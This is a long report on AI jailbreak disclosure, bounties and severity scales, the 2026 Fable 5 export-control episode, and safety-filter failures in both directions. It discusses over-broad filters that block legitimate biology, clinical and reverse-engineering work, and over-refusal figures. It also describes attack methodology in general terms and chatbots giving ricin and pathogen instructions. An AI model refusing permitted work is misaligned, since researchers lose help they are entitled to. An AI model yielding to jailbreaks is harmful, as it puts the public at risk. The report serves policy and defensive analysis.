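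Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) found in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report jailbreaks. They report that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) either exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws or have no such programme. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs the testing organisation FAR.AI.

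xAI directs reports about its models to an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent it a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

### The case for paying outsiders

Anthropic's 2025 safety argument for Opus 4 depended on learning of jailbreaks soon after someone found them. A bounty gives the finder a reason to report a jailbreak rather than sell it. Anthropic has argued that a malicious researcher may choose the black market if no legitimate channel pays well. The company also accepts reports of universal jailbreaks that people find on social media and other public platforms.

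Outsiders may also have ideas that the provider's own staff don't, and the provider pays them only if they succeed. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours on high-end AI chips searching automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. At an assumed price of $1 an hour, that search would cost about $700,000, as much as fourteen top bounties. Automated search can run continuously, as OpenAI says it will while GPT-5.6 is in use, but a person may think of a kind of attack that the search wasn't built to try.

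Finally, a bounty can provide evidence that the safeguards work, which both companies' policies require before they release their most capable models. But an unclaimed prize is weak evidence if few people tried hard to win it.

### What an unclaimed prize is worth

Let *p* be the provider's estimate, before the contest, that a universal jailbreak exists that a skilled attacker could find. Let *d* be the chance that the contest would find it if it exists. If nobody claims the prize, the estimate should fall to

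*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

If *p* were 50%, for example, and a well-attended contest with a 60% chance of finding the jailbreak found nothing, the estimate would fall to about 29%. If a small contest with a 20% chance found nothing, the estimate would fall only to 44%, so the provider would learn little.

To judge *d*, outsiders need to know how many people took part, how skilled they were and how long they tried. Anthropic published attack queries and estimated hours for the systems it compared in January 2026. OpenAI's announcements of new bounties give no results from the earlier ones, not even whether anyone won. Its programme for ordinary security flaws does have a public count, with 409 reports rewarded since April 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*.

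Even a well-documented bounty can miss jailbreaks. Outside experts broke Anthropic's cascade of two classifiers with universal jailbreaks that participants in its bounty had not found.

One reason is that people willing to join may differ from the people the provider worries about. Applicants have to identify themselves, convince the provider that they are trustworthy and agree not to publish. A criminal would avoid revealing their identity, and many researchers object to the ban on publishing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that commenters on Hacker News, a technology forum, were largely critical of the GPT-5.5 bounty. One said the work matched their interests but that signing an NDA was "a lot to ask".

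The pay may not attract enough effort either. A hypothetical tester with a 5% chance of success after 100 hours of work can expect $25 an hour from a $50,000 prize, and half that from the original $25,000. The tester also risks being beaten by someone else or having the grading disputed, and the NDA rules out the public credit that might have made up for low pay. A secret jailbreak could be worth far more than $50,000 to a group that wants a biological weapon, so the bounty works best on finders who would rather not sell to such a group.

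Some models are cheap to jailbreak. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) put the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, at a cost of more than $14,200. The two resistant models come from the companies that run jailbreak bounties, but those companies have also invested heavily in classifiers, so bounties alone can't explain the difference.

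### Who grades the reports, and who hears about them

The provider that receives a report also decides how serious it is. Anthropic applies its "sole criteria and discretion", and neither company publishes its full rubric. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that providers have a reason to underrate findings, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Gleave says that although FAR.AI has personal contacts at the companies, the companies still dispute the severity of its reports, set their own repair schedules and don't guarantee that they will act. He and Barton-Cooper want providers to publish rubrics detailed enough for an expert to apply, and to allow appeals to an independent assessor.

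Secrecy is easier to justify for weapons jailbreaks than for most software flaws. Anyone who sees a working jailbreak before it is fixed can use it to collect answers that remain dangerous after the fix. But Anthropic's ban on disclosure continues after the fix, when publishing a general description of the method would carry less risk. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose NDAs that permanently protect full prompts and harmful answers but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a fixed waiting period.

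They would also allow researchers to tell governments and other affected companies. It is unclear whether the present NDAs let someone who reports a jailbreak to OpenAI warn Anthropic that it also works on Claude. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has an agreement that lets members share such information, but how much they use it is not public.

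Anthropic has a more open arrangement for cyber misuse. After restoring access to Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, it opened a HackerOne channel for reports of cyber jailbreaks in the model. Anyone can use the channel without signing an NDA, publish the finding after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other companies, but Anthropic does not pay for reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the openness to pressure from the US government, which had reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 days after its launch over an alleged cyber jailbreak. They want the same terms, plus payment, for reports of CBRN jailbreaks.

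### Protection for people outside the programmes

Someone who tests a model without an invitation has to ask for things the provider forbids. Monitoring doesn't reveal the person's motives, so a researcher who wants to report a weakness may lose the account before finding one. The researcher may also fear a lawsuit.

Security researchers often rely on a safe harbour, a company's promise not to take legal action against people who test its systems in good faith and follow its rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave doubt that such promises clearly protect jailbreak research, since many security programmes explicitly exclude jailbreaks. The HackerOne record of a security-reporting programme that Anthropic (2026) had closed lists the platform's "gold standard" safe harbour as in force, but the field for a separate AI safe harbour is blank. A blank field in a closed programme's record is weak evidence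 of uncertainty about protection, and it does not mean that Anthropic would punish anyone.

The argument for protection is that providers lose reports without it. A researcher who can't join a bounty or won't sign the NDA can stay silent or publish the jailbreak, and publishing it exposes everyone to the risk until the provider fixes the flaw. Protection could require researchers, for example, to report promptly and not publish before a fix, so that it would not cover someone who collected the answers and kept them.

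OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly responded by authorising selected people in advance. This makes sense for monitors, because if people could avoid a ban by saying they were doing research, attackers would say so too. Promising protection only after someone reports a jailbreak avoids part of this problem, but an attacker could still use the model for weeks and file a report only when caught.

Google, by contrast, says it excludes jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it prefers the reporting tools built into its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried those tools and found that users can mark a response as unsafe or file a legal complaint about it, but can't describe how they got it and have no assurance that anyone will act. They also dispute that fixes take so long. Anthropic's test of rapid repair supports this view for variations of known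 attacks, though the repaired filter also blocked more harmless biology content.

Companies may also avoid reports for legal reasons. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a record showing a company knew of a danger could help someone sue it for negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of such lawsuits may explain some of the silence, though they have no direct evidence of this at xAI. They note that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill limiting liability for mass harm linked to advanced AI, then retreated after a public backlash.

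In the longer term, they propose an independent clearing house that would check researchers' identities, grade reports by a common standard, warn all affected companies at once and allow publication after a limited delay. The identity checks would partly address the worry that attackers would pose as researchers. The clearing house would be modeled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the center's process, though it works only if the AI companies choose to respond.

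### A common scale for jailbreaks

A clearing house would need a common way to grade reports. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework, which covers jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. According to Business Standard, it is meant to help companies decide which jailbreaks to fix first. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

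The framework gives each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3. Two measure severity (how much harm the jailbreak could do), and two measure likelihood (how easily someone could find and use it). Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the ends of each scale as follows.

| Score | Part of the rating | 0 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Severity | No better than existing tools or models | Similar to the model without safeguards |
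| Capability scope | Severity | Works for one action or target only | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | Likelihood | Needs a highly knowledgeable person to steer it | A novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Likelihood | Needs great expense, privileged access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

The severity and likelihood scores add up to a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and sets both a minimum and a maximum for the other scores. This is useful if, for example, a provider receives reports of two jailbreaks on the same day and has one team to fix them.

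| Invented finding | Gain | Scope | Deployment | Discovery | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt posted online gets the model to help flood one website with traffic | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| A secret method gets expert help with finding software flaws and with writing malware, but only a specialist can use it | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The sums are equal, but the first jailbreak gives an attacker nothing they can't already get elsewhere. Capability gain sets a ceiling on its rating, so the rating stays low however many people know about the jailbreak, and the provider can handle it under its normal rules. The second jailbreak gives a specialist almost everything the safeguards were meant to block. The floor keeps its rating from falling too far just because the method is secret and hard to use, so the team should repair it first. If the finder published the method the next day, its discovery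 score would rise to 3 and its sum to 9, making the repair more urgent.

Anthropic had published a similar draft in July 2026, developed with partners including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The draft adds up four scores for each jailbreak and uses the total to assign one of five levels, each meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain gets the lowest level, whatever its other scores. Assessors can raise the calculated level, for example when the company has no quick way to fix the jailbreak, but they can't lower it.

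The draft illustrates its moving baseline with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then would have had a high rating, but one that did so today would have a gain of zero because ordinary scanning tools already detect it.

Earlier scales measure different things. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives a score out of 10 based on the share of companies and models a jailbreak affects, the range of subjects it works on and the quality of the answers:

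score = 10 × (0.25 × companies + 0.15 × models + 0.30 × subjects + 0.30 × quality)

In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak that works on three of five companies, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with 80% quality, scores 6.95. The formula directly rewards reports of jailbreaks that affect several companies, which none of the Forum's four scores does. But it doesn't measure whether the answers help an attacker do anything new, so a jailbreak that produces accurate but widely available information can score well.

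Adapting the Forum's framework to biology would take more than changing the examples. Assessors can try a cyberattack on a test network, but they can't safely grow a pathogen to find out whether a model's instructions work. Breadth might also deserve more weight, because a beginner in Anthropic's threat model needs help with many steps. Ease of deployment would be less informative if it measured automation, since someone still has to do the laboratory work.

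The moving baseline would be the hardest part to carry over. The Forum compares a jailbroken model with what attackers can already use, including other models with weaker safeguards. If one company's model gave weapons help after a $58 search, a jailbreak that got the same help from a better-protected model could score zero for capability gain. That may fairly estimate the extra danger from one jailbreak, but if every company reasoned this way, each could treat its own failure as minor because the others had failed too. Anthropic's 2025 safety argument for Opus 4 instead measured added risk against the tools available in 2023, a baseline that a competitor's weak safeguards can't change.

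## June to August 2026: how strict the filters should be

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters that it knew would block many harmless questions about biology and computer security. Three days later it withdrew the model from all customers because the US government had learned of a way past the security filter. Users also complained that the filters blocked too much, and in August the company narrowed the biology filter.

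### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. Fable 5, for the general public, has strong safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and at first the company gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. In the worst case, a jailbreak of Fable would give anyone the abilities of Mythos.

The reported bypass was much more limited, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon researchers had used prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government said only that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, and CNN learned that the partner was Amazon (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced*).

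On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter imposing export controls on both models. According to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, the company needed US permission before any foreign national, anywhere, could use them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the order covered the company's own foreign employees and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known use of US export controls of this kind.

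Anthropic complied but disputed the reasons. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In its own tests, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration. If those tests are right, the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in that conclusion, although it says it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government.

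The two sides spent the next two weeks negotiating. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some US organisations. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The company says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

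The department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks in the models, work with the government on standards for future releases, and tell the government about malicious activity, according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick quoted in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to new models and their safeguards.

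The new classifier wrongly flags more routine coding and debugging than the old one did. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique had only got the model to do ordinary defensive work, so the change obstructed programmers while preventing little or no harm. Anthropic reversed part of this policy in September. According to its *Made with Fable 5.1*, people can now use the next version of the model to find vulnerabilities, but not to develop exploits for them. Finding vulnerabilities was most of what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do.

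### Blocking on a small chance of harm

Anthropic made the safety margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier release. The margin is the set of requests that Anthropic deliberately blocks even though they have only a small chance of being harmful. Blocking them makes the company more confident that it has caught all the more dangerous requests.

A wider margin also leaves room for more minor jailbreaks, which get answers that the filter would have blocked only as a precaution. Anthropic puts the Amazon technique in this group. A strict filter can therefore look weaker than a lenient one if people simply count the ways past it, which is a good reason to judge a bypass by what it exposes. Anthropic complained that if the government recalled a model over every narrow bypass, no company could release a new one.

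How wide the margin should be depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *M* the cost of answering a harmful request and *W* the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *W*

which is the same as *p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*). Suppose a provider thinks that answering a harmful biology question is 100,000 times as costly as blocking a harmless one. It should then block any question with more than about one chance in 100,000 of being harmful, even though nearly all the people it blocks at that level are innocent.

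Nobody can measure *M* with any confidence. The harm from a biological attack could be enormous, but one answer is only a small part of what a beginner would need, and some of the same help may be available elsewhere. Much of the disagreement about strict filters comes from different guesses about *M*. Providers have more control over the other two quantities. They can reduce *W* by giving blocked users something useful, and they can estimate *p* better by training a more accurate classifier or finding out who is asking.

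### The biology filter before and after August

Anthropic defends its launch filter, which blocked nearly all biology, as necessary to release Fable 5. Its tests indicated that the model could give someone developing a biological weapon help that they could not find anywhere else. The alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while researchers refined the filter, which would have made programmers and other users wait too.

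Anthropic released the refined version on 7 August. To make it, the company first rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in much more detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes. It then produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally blocked harmful and dual-use research.

In the company's tests, the update reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. The new filter is meant to allow questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork, and to let doctors and nurses get more help with clinical tasks.

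| Type of request | Fable 5 at launch in June | Fable 5 after 7 August |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday health and school biology | Mostly sent to a weaker model | Mostly answered |
| Clinical work by health professionals | Mostly sent to a weaker model | More of it answered |
| Virology, toxicology and molecular design | Sent to a weaker model | Sent to a weaker model |
| Clearly harmful requests | Sent to a weaker model | Sent to a weaker model |

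If the mix of questions stayed the same, Anthropic later decided it could allow about 85 of every 100 requests that the launch filter diverted. But Anthropic has described the 85% figure inconsistently. In August it applied the figure to all biology-related fallbacks, and in September to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the September description is accurate, biology fallbacks overall may have fallen by less than 85%.

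The announcement gives no absolute rates, so a doctor can't tell from it how often the filter will interrupt. It also gives no recall figure for either version. A company could cut fallbacks by 85% by raising the filter's threshold, but the filter would then miss more dangerous requests. Anthropic's 2025 research found that retraining on better examples of harmless biology can avoid this, but outsiders can't tell from the published figures how far it did so here.

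Anthropic's estimate for its cybersecurity filter has a similar problem. Anthropic expects users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to see about 60% fewer interventions per session with Fable 5.1. Part of that reduction comes from allowing people to look for vulnerabilities, which the old filter blocked on purpose, so the 60% combines the effects of making the filter more permissive and making it more accurate.

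### What a blocked user gets

In Anthropic's earlier design, a chat stopped when it set off the filters on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the user could continue with the older Sonnet 4 or send feedback, according to *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's safety filters*. On the same help page, Anthropic advises developers to simplify long instructions and avoid encoded text, which can look like an attempt to hide something. It also suggests rephrasing requests to avoid biology if their product doesn't need it, but this doesn't help biologists.

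Fable 5 instead tells the user and switches to a weaker model, at first Opus 4.8 and later Opus 5 for biology. A wrong block therefore does much less harm, which makes a wide margin easier to defend.

When the filter sends a user from a Fable model to Opus 5, how much the user loses depends on the gap between the two models. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reports 24.7% for Fable 5 and 29.0% for Opus 5, a difference within the margin of error. Fable 5.1 scored 52.6%, so its users lose more when they are sent to the older Opus 5. Anthropic ran the Fable models with their safeguards on, and Opus 5 completed any biology tasks they blocked, so the scores understate what Fable could do in biology without the filter.

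Molecular design is one example of what the filters keep from biologists. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins that attach to particular targets in the body, an early step in developing many drugs, and two outside organisations tested the designs in the laboratory. Across 12 targets, nearly half of the designs worked, compared with the 10–15% that Anthropic says is typical for the field. Fable 5.1 is the same model, but it sends such work to Opus.

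A genomics researcher describes a less helpful result in *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum. The researcher left Codex working overnight before a deadline in August, but it stopped and displayed a notice that it could not show the content and that eligible researchers could apply for trusted access. When the researcher asked for whatever part of the answer was allowed, the same notice appeared.

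### Complaints and error rates

Other scientists in the thread report similar trouble. A virologist in Taiwan asked whether the acidity inside cells changes while an enterovirus multiplies in them, and got no answer. A diabetes researcher says GPT-6 Astra pauses for extra checking at every turn and sometimes blocks harmless requests. Another user could not get a finished manuscript proofread. In *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a researcher accepts the need for safeguards but asks whether models could recognise a good purpose.

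Security researchers have met the same problem with reverse engineering, which means taking a finished product apart to learn how it works, whether to repair it, find security flaws or attack it. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* describes Claude Code users getting warnings and refusals when they tried to turn compiled software back into readable code. One person claimed that OpenAI had banned their account for using Codex to examine Samsung televisions. Tarun Gogineni, an engineer at OpenAI, replied that the company does not prohibit reverse engineering, that the blocks were largely accidental and that it was fixing them.

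The article's headline suggests that the companies were stopping people from removing advertisements, but the article says there is no evidence that ad removal triggered the restrictions. Some of Anthropic's blocking is intentional. Fable 5.1 still redirects requests to scan compiled programs for vulnerabilities, and legitimate researchers often run such scans.

The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* reports that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were working with pathogen information during a hantavirus outbreak. This is the most striking complaint and the hardest to check, because the body of the article gives it one sentence and does not name the model, describe the questions, or quote the CDC or Anthropic.

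Given the dates, Fable 5 is unlikely to have caused the problem. Doctors first identified hantavirus in a patient from a cruise ship on 2 May, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The CDC is not even a player* (2026), and the CDC (2026) ended its response in the week of 24 June. During those weeks, Fable 5 was available only from 9 to 12 June. An older model could well have caused the problem. In pell's *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, a Hacker News user asked Claude Opus 4.7 how it would develop a hantavirus vaccine, and the filter paused the chat. If the CDC story is accurate, it is a serious example of a filter obstructing the people who protect the public from disease, but it is not evidence about how well the Fable 5 filter worked.

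These accounts show that filters block legitimate work, but not how often. People whose questions go through have no reason to post about it, and the posts rarely include enough of the conversation for others to judge whether a block was a mistake. Measuring the rate requires testing the filters on requests known to be harmless.

A filter can wrongly block few exchanges overall and still block biologists often enough to anger them. Suppose a hypothetical provider handles 10 million harmless exchanges and its filter wrongly blocks 0.05% of them, or 5,000. If 10,000 of the harmless exchanges come from working biologists, and half of the wrong blocks fall on them, the filter blocks 25% of their exchanges. A provider that publishes only the overall rate leaves out the rate that matters most to the people affected.

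Few outside measurements show how filters affect biologists. *A data brief on frontier LLMs and biosafety*, an anonymous web page, reports that GPT-5 refused 56% of harmless questions about laboratory biology and every dual-use question in its test. Because the source is anonymous, the result needs confirmation before anyone relies on it, and it concerns a model from 2025. But this is the right kind of test, because it measures wrong refusals and dual-use refusals on the same model.

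### Who gets trusted access

Providers offer trusted access so that strict filters don't block legitimate researchers. A virology question from a vetted vaccine laboratory is less likely to be harmful than the same question from an unvetted user, so the provider can answer the laboratory and still block the unvetted user.

Anthropic has separate programs for security and biology. Its Cyber Verification Program gives people doing defensive security work access to certain Opus and Sonnet models with looser cyber safeguards, and Anthropic plans to add Mythos models. The Life Sciences Verification Program lets professionals use Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for research and drug development, while all its other safeguards stay on. Anthropic developed the biology program for Mythos with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by the end of August. In September it said that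 only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, and that it was working with the government to add others in the United States and abroad.

Few biologists could therefore use the scheme when Anthropic narrowed the public filter. A scientist can also pass one of the company's identity checks without gaining access to the scheme. In late August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to laboratories led by a principal investigator at an academic or nonprofit institution. Biologists and chemists who qualify still get only Opus models for their research.

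Critics of OpenAI mainly object that it vets institutions rather than people. Users in the forum thread say they can't apply with a personal account, even though many scientists pay for their own subscriptions. The Taiwanese virologist's university has no institutional account and no money to buy one. The genomics researcher, who writes about conditions in Brazil, points out that scientists there already have less access to computing, software and laboratory supplies. Vetting by institution adds to that disadvantage, because the researchers it excludes are often those who could gain most from a cheap assistant.

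An American doctoral student in immunology proposes that OpenAI vet individuals once a year. The company would check each applicant's background and publications, ask for proof that they work in biology, and give them a questionnaire. The student concedes that background checks would be harder for people outside the United States. A publication check would also exclude many students early in their careers. Still, individual vetting is a reasonable answer to the main complaint, and a provider could limit the risk by giving individuals less freedom than it gives a well-secured laboratory.

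Affiliation with a real institution is weak evidence of safety. Wain-Hobson's *Anthropic Park* quotes a case from Anthropic's September 2026 threat report in which a researcher planned to adapt bird flu to spread through the air between mammals. The company said the researcher worked in "a credible institutional context" and that the group probably had the virus. In another case, a grant application to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible seemed to come from civilian researchers, but they intended to do the work at a military institute. Checking that an employer exists would not have revealed the danger in either project. Whoever vets applicants also has to find out what they intend to do, and keep monitoring their accounts afterwards.

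The bird flu researcher would probably have failed even a simple check, because they reached Claude from an unsupported region through a rented US server and an anonymous email account. Someone with a real job and an ordinary connection would be harder to exclude. An exempted account is also worth stealing, like the exempt API keys that worried Anthropic in 2025.

Government officials may know about a foreign institute's military connections when a company doesn't, but they may also decide who gets access for reasons that have little to do with biosafety. The June order restricted people by nationality, whatever their work. When the administration then asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners, its chief executive, Sam Altman, supported extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers". A Brazilian or Taiwanese virologist has particular reason to worry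 about a scheme that starts with US organisations.

### Broad or narrow

The case for a broad filter is strongest when a model has just become much more capable and nobody knows how people will misuse it, because a provider can loosen a filter later but can't take back answers the model has already given. Anthropic's tests in 2025 indicated that its models could not yet give meaningful help with dangerous biological research, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, but its newer models are better able to complete complex work. Susan Monarez, a former CDC director who reviewed the company's threat report, said it gave real-world evidence that people were covertly trying to use AI to improve their chances of making harmful pathogens.

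That argument doesn't justify blocking questions about blood tests for long. The August revision suggests that Anthropic could separate most of these from research biology within about two months, so other providers would need a good reason to take longer. The choice is harder for virology and molecular design, where the same answer can help a drug developer or an attacker. A broad public filter in these fields is defensible only if real scientists have another way to get access, and by September Anthropic had provided one to very few of them.

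A flag from a broad filter also gives the provider less information about the user. If the filter flags every virology question, reviewers need other evidence to find the few dangerous users among everyone who asked about a virus. A narrower filter produces fewer flags, and each one is stronger evidence of danger, provided the filter's recall stays high.

Finally, blocking protects less when people can take the same question to another model. The chikungunya researchers used a third-party platform that automatically sent their rejected prompts to another AI model, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. Legitimate users also switch. Matt Brown, a security consultant who had run into similar restrictions, used GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download and run, to find hidden Bluetooth commands in the gas monitor on his propane tank.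 Anthropic can reply that the other models are worse at biology, so an attacker who switches gets less help. That argument holds only while Fable has abilities that unguarded models lack, so the company will have to keep testing whether it does.

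## July to November 2026: dangerous answers that got through

Scientists complained that filters blocked too much, but dangerous answers were still reaching users. Between July and November 2026, the Wall Street Journal, the testing organisation FAR.AI, the technology company Cisco and investigators working for the US Congress all reported such failures. The four measured different things, and some of the failures had little to do with CBRN classifiers.

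### What ChatGPT users received

On 25 July the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons since the summer of 2025, and that some had received detailed answers. The newspaper's sources included current and former employees of OpenAI and other AI companies, as well as policy advisers and weapons researchers, according to *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026).

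OpenAI's systems blocked most of the requests, according to Business Today's *OpenAI's GPT 5 was labelled a high risk AI model*. But some users got step-by-step instructions that employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate".

*WSJ*, a summary by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, gives examples of the requests and ChatGPT's answers. By OpenAI's count, most of the requests were about poisons. Some users asked how to spread pathogens through the air, and one asked how to change the measles virus so that an outbreak would resist the vaccine. ChatGPT gave instructions in these cases. It also gave detailed instructions for making ricin, a potent poison, to a user who then said they intended to kill their parents.

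That user stated a motive, but most people who ask about poisons presumably don't. They could be novelists, students or people testing what the chatbot will say. Pearl thinks the newspaper strongly implies, without fully stating, that these were real uses and not safety exercises. Even if every user was real, far fewer than "hundreds" could have meant harm.

The number of dangerous answers is also uncertain, because "hundreds" refers to the people who asked. If 500 people each made one request and OpenAI's monitor caught 80% of them, roughly the rate the company's July 2025 figures imply, about 100 requests would have got past it. The model would have refused some of those.

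OpenAI told the newspaper that it designs its models to refuse harmful requests, tests them before release, and can identify and disrupt attempts to get harmful biological information. This is consistent with the report, because OpenAI did identify and ban these users, though it didn't tell the police and some users had already received their answers.

OpenAI treated GPT-5's reasoning versions as High risk in biology when it released them in August 2025. Employees kept finding problematic answers after the release, but the company still lowered the rating that autumn, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. Executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because refusals could block health researchers.

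Under OpenAI's framework, a High rating triggers the requirement for strong safeguards before release, so lowering the rating while staff are still finding dangerous answers calls for a public explanation. A company can have good reasons to lower a rating, such as new tests showing that a model helps novices less than it feared. The wish to avoid needless refusals is easier to defend, given how many biologists were complaining about them.

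### Noticed, but too late

OpenAI must have detected the exchanges that led to bans, although its safeguards had failed to block the answers. If it had missed an exchange completely, it would have had no reason to ban the user, and its employees would have had nothing to tell a journalist. The newspaper's cases therefore leave out an unknown number of exchanges that OpenAI never detected. For example, if OpenAI later noticed three in four of the dangerous answers it had failed to block, 300 known cases would mean another 100 undetected ones.

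A provider can notice a dangerous exchange too late for several reasons. Its offline monitor may be more accurate than the faster one that checks replies in real time. It may also set a lower threshold for review than for blocking, so that a reply with a middling score goes to both the user and a reviewer. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's safeguards for ChatGPT agent included systems that flagged potentially unsafe requests for expert review. An expert can't assess a conversation in the few seconds before a user expects a reply, so expert review prevents the first answer only if the system holds it back.

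Some answers may also have got through because of their subject. The first stage of OpenAI's 2025 monitor selected text about biology, but many poisons are ordinary chemicals, so a question about one might not have reached the second stage. A question about ricin should have, because ricin comes from a plant. Each of these explanations would need a different fix, such as a better real-time classifier or a wider list of subjects.

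A late ban is much more useful against some weapons than others. Someone trying to grow a pathogen would probably need help for weeks, so losing the account after a few answers would be a serious setback. A poisoner may need only one answer, and the user who asked about ricin already had the instructions when OpenAI closed the account. Most of the requests concerned poisons, so OpenAI was often relying on bans where they help least.

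### What it costs to find a reliable jailbreak

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), published by FAR.AI on 29 July, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works reliably, rather than looking for individual bad answers. The researchers collected 67 jailbreak components, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. Software chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500.

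The attacks targeted 360 forbidden requests, divided equally among chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half the requests were highly technical, and outside experts reviewed those. The other half were simpler and more obviously harmful. Trying every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers tested each attack in stages, separately for each model and subject:

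1. They tried it on 8 requests and continued if it worked on at least half.
2. They tried it on 24 new requests and again continued if it worked on at least half.
3. They tried it on all 72 requests in the subject and counted it as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75%.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
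|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, reports that the cost for Grok 4.5 fell to $24 for cyberattacks alone. More than three quarters of the attacks the expert chose worked on Grok 4.5 in at least one subject, which is even more worrying than the prices. Two older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, withstood all 1,500 attacks. The security company F5 (2026) also put Claude Fable 5 at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom of its August index.

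The zeros mean that working attacks are rare in this collection, but some could still exist. If 0.3% of the possible combinations worked, a random sample of 1,000 would still miss all of them about 5% of the time. The components allow more than 100 million combinations, so 0.3% would be over 300,000 working attacks. Timm and colleagues also left out methods that adjust an attack in response to the model's replies, which a determined person would try. The price assumes that the attacker has FAR.AI's software, so it is better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

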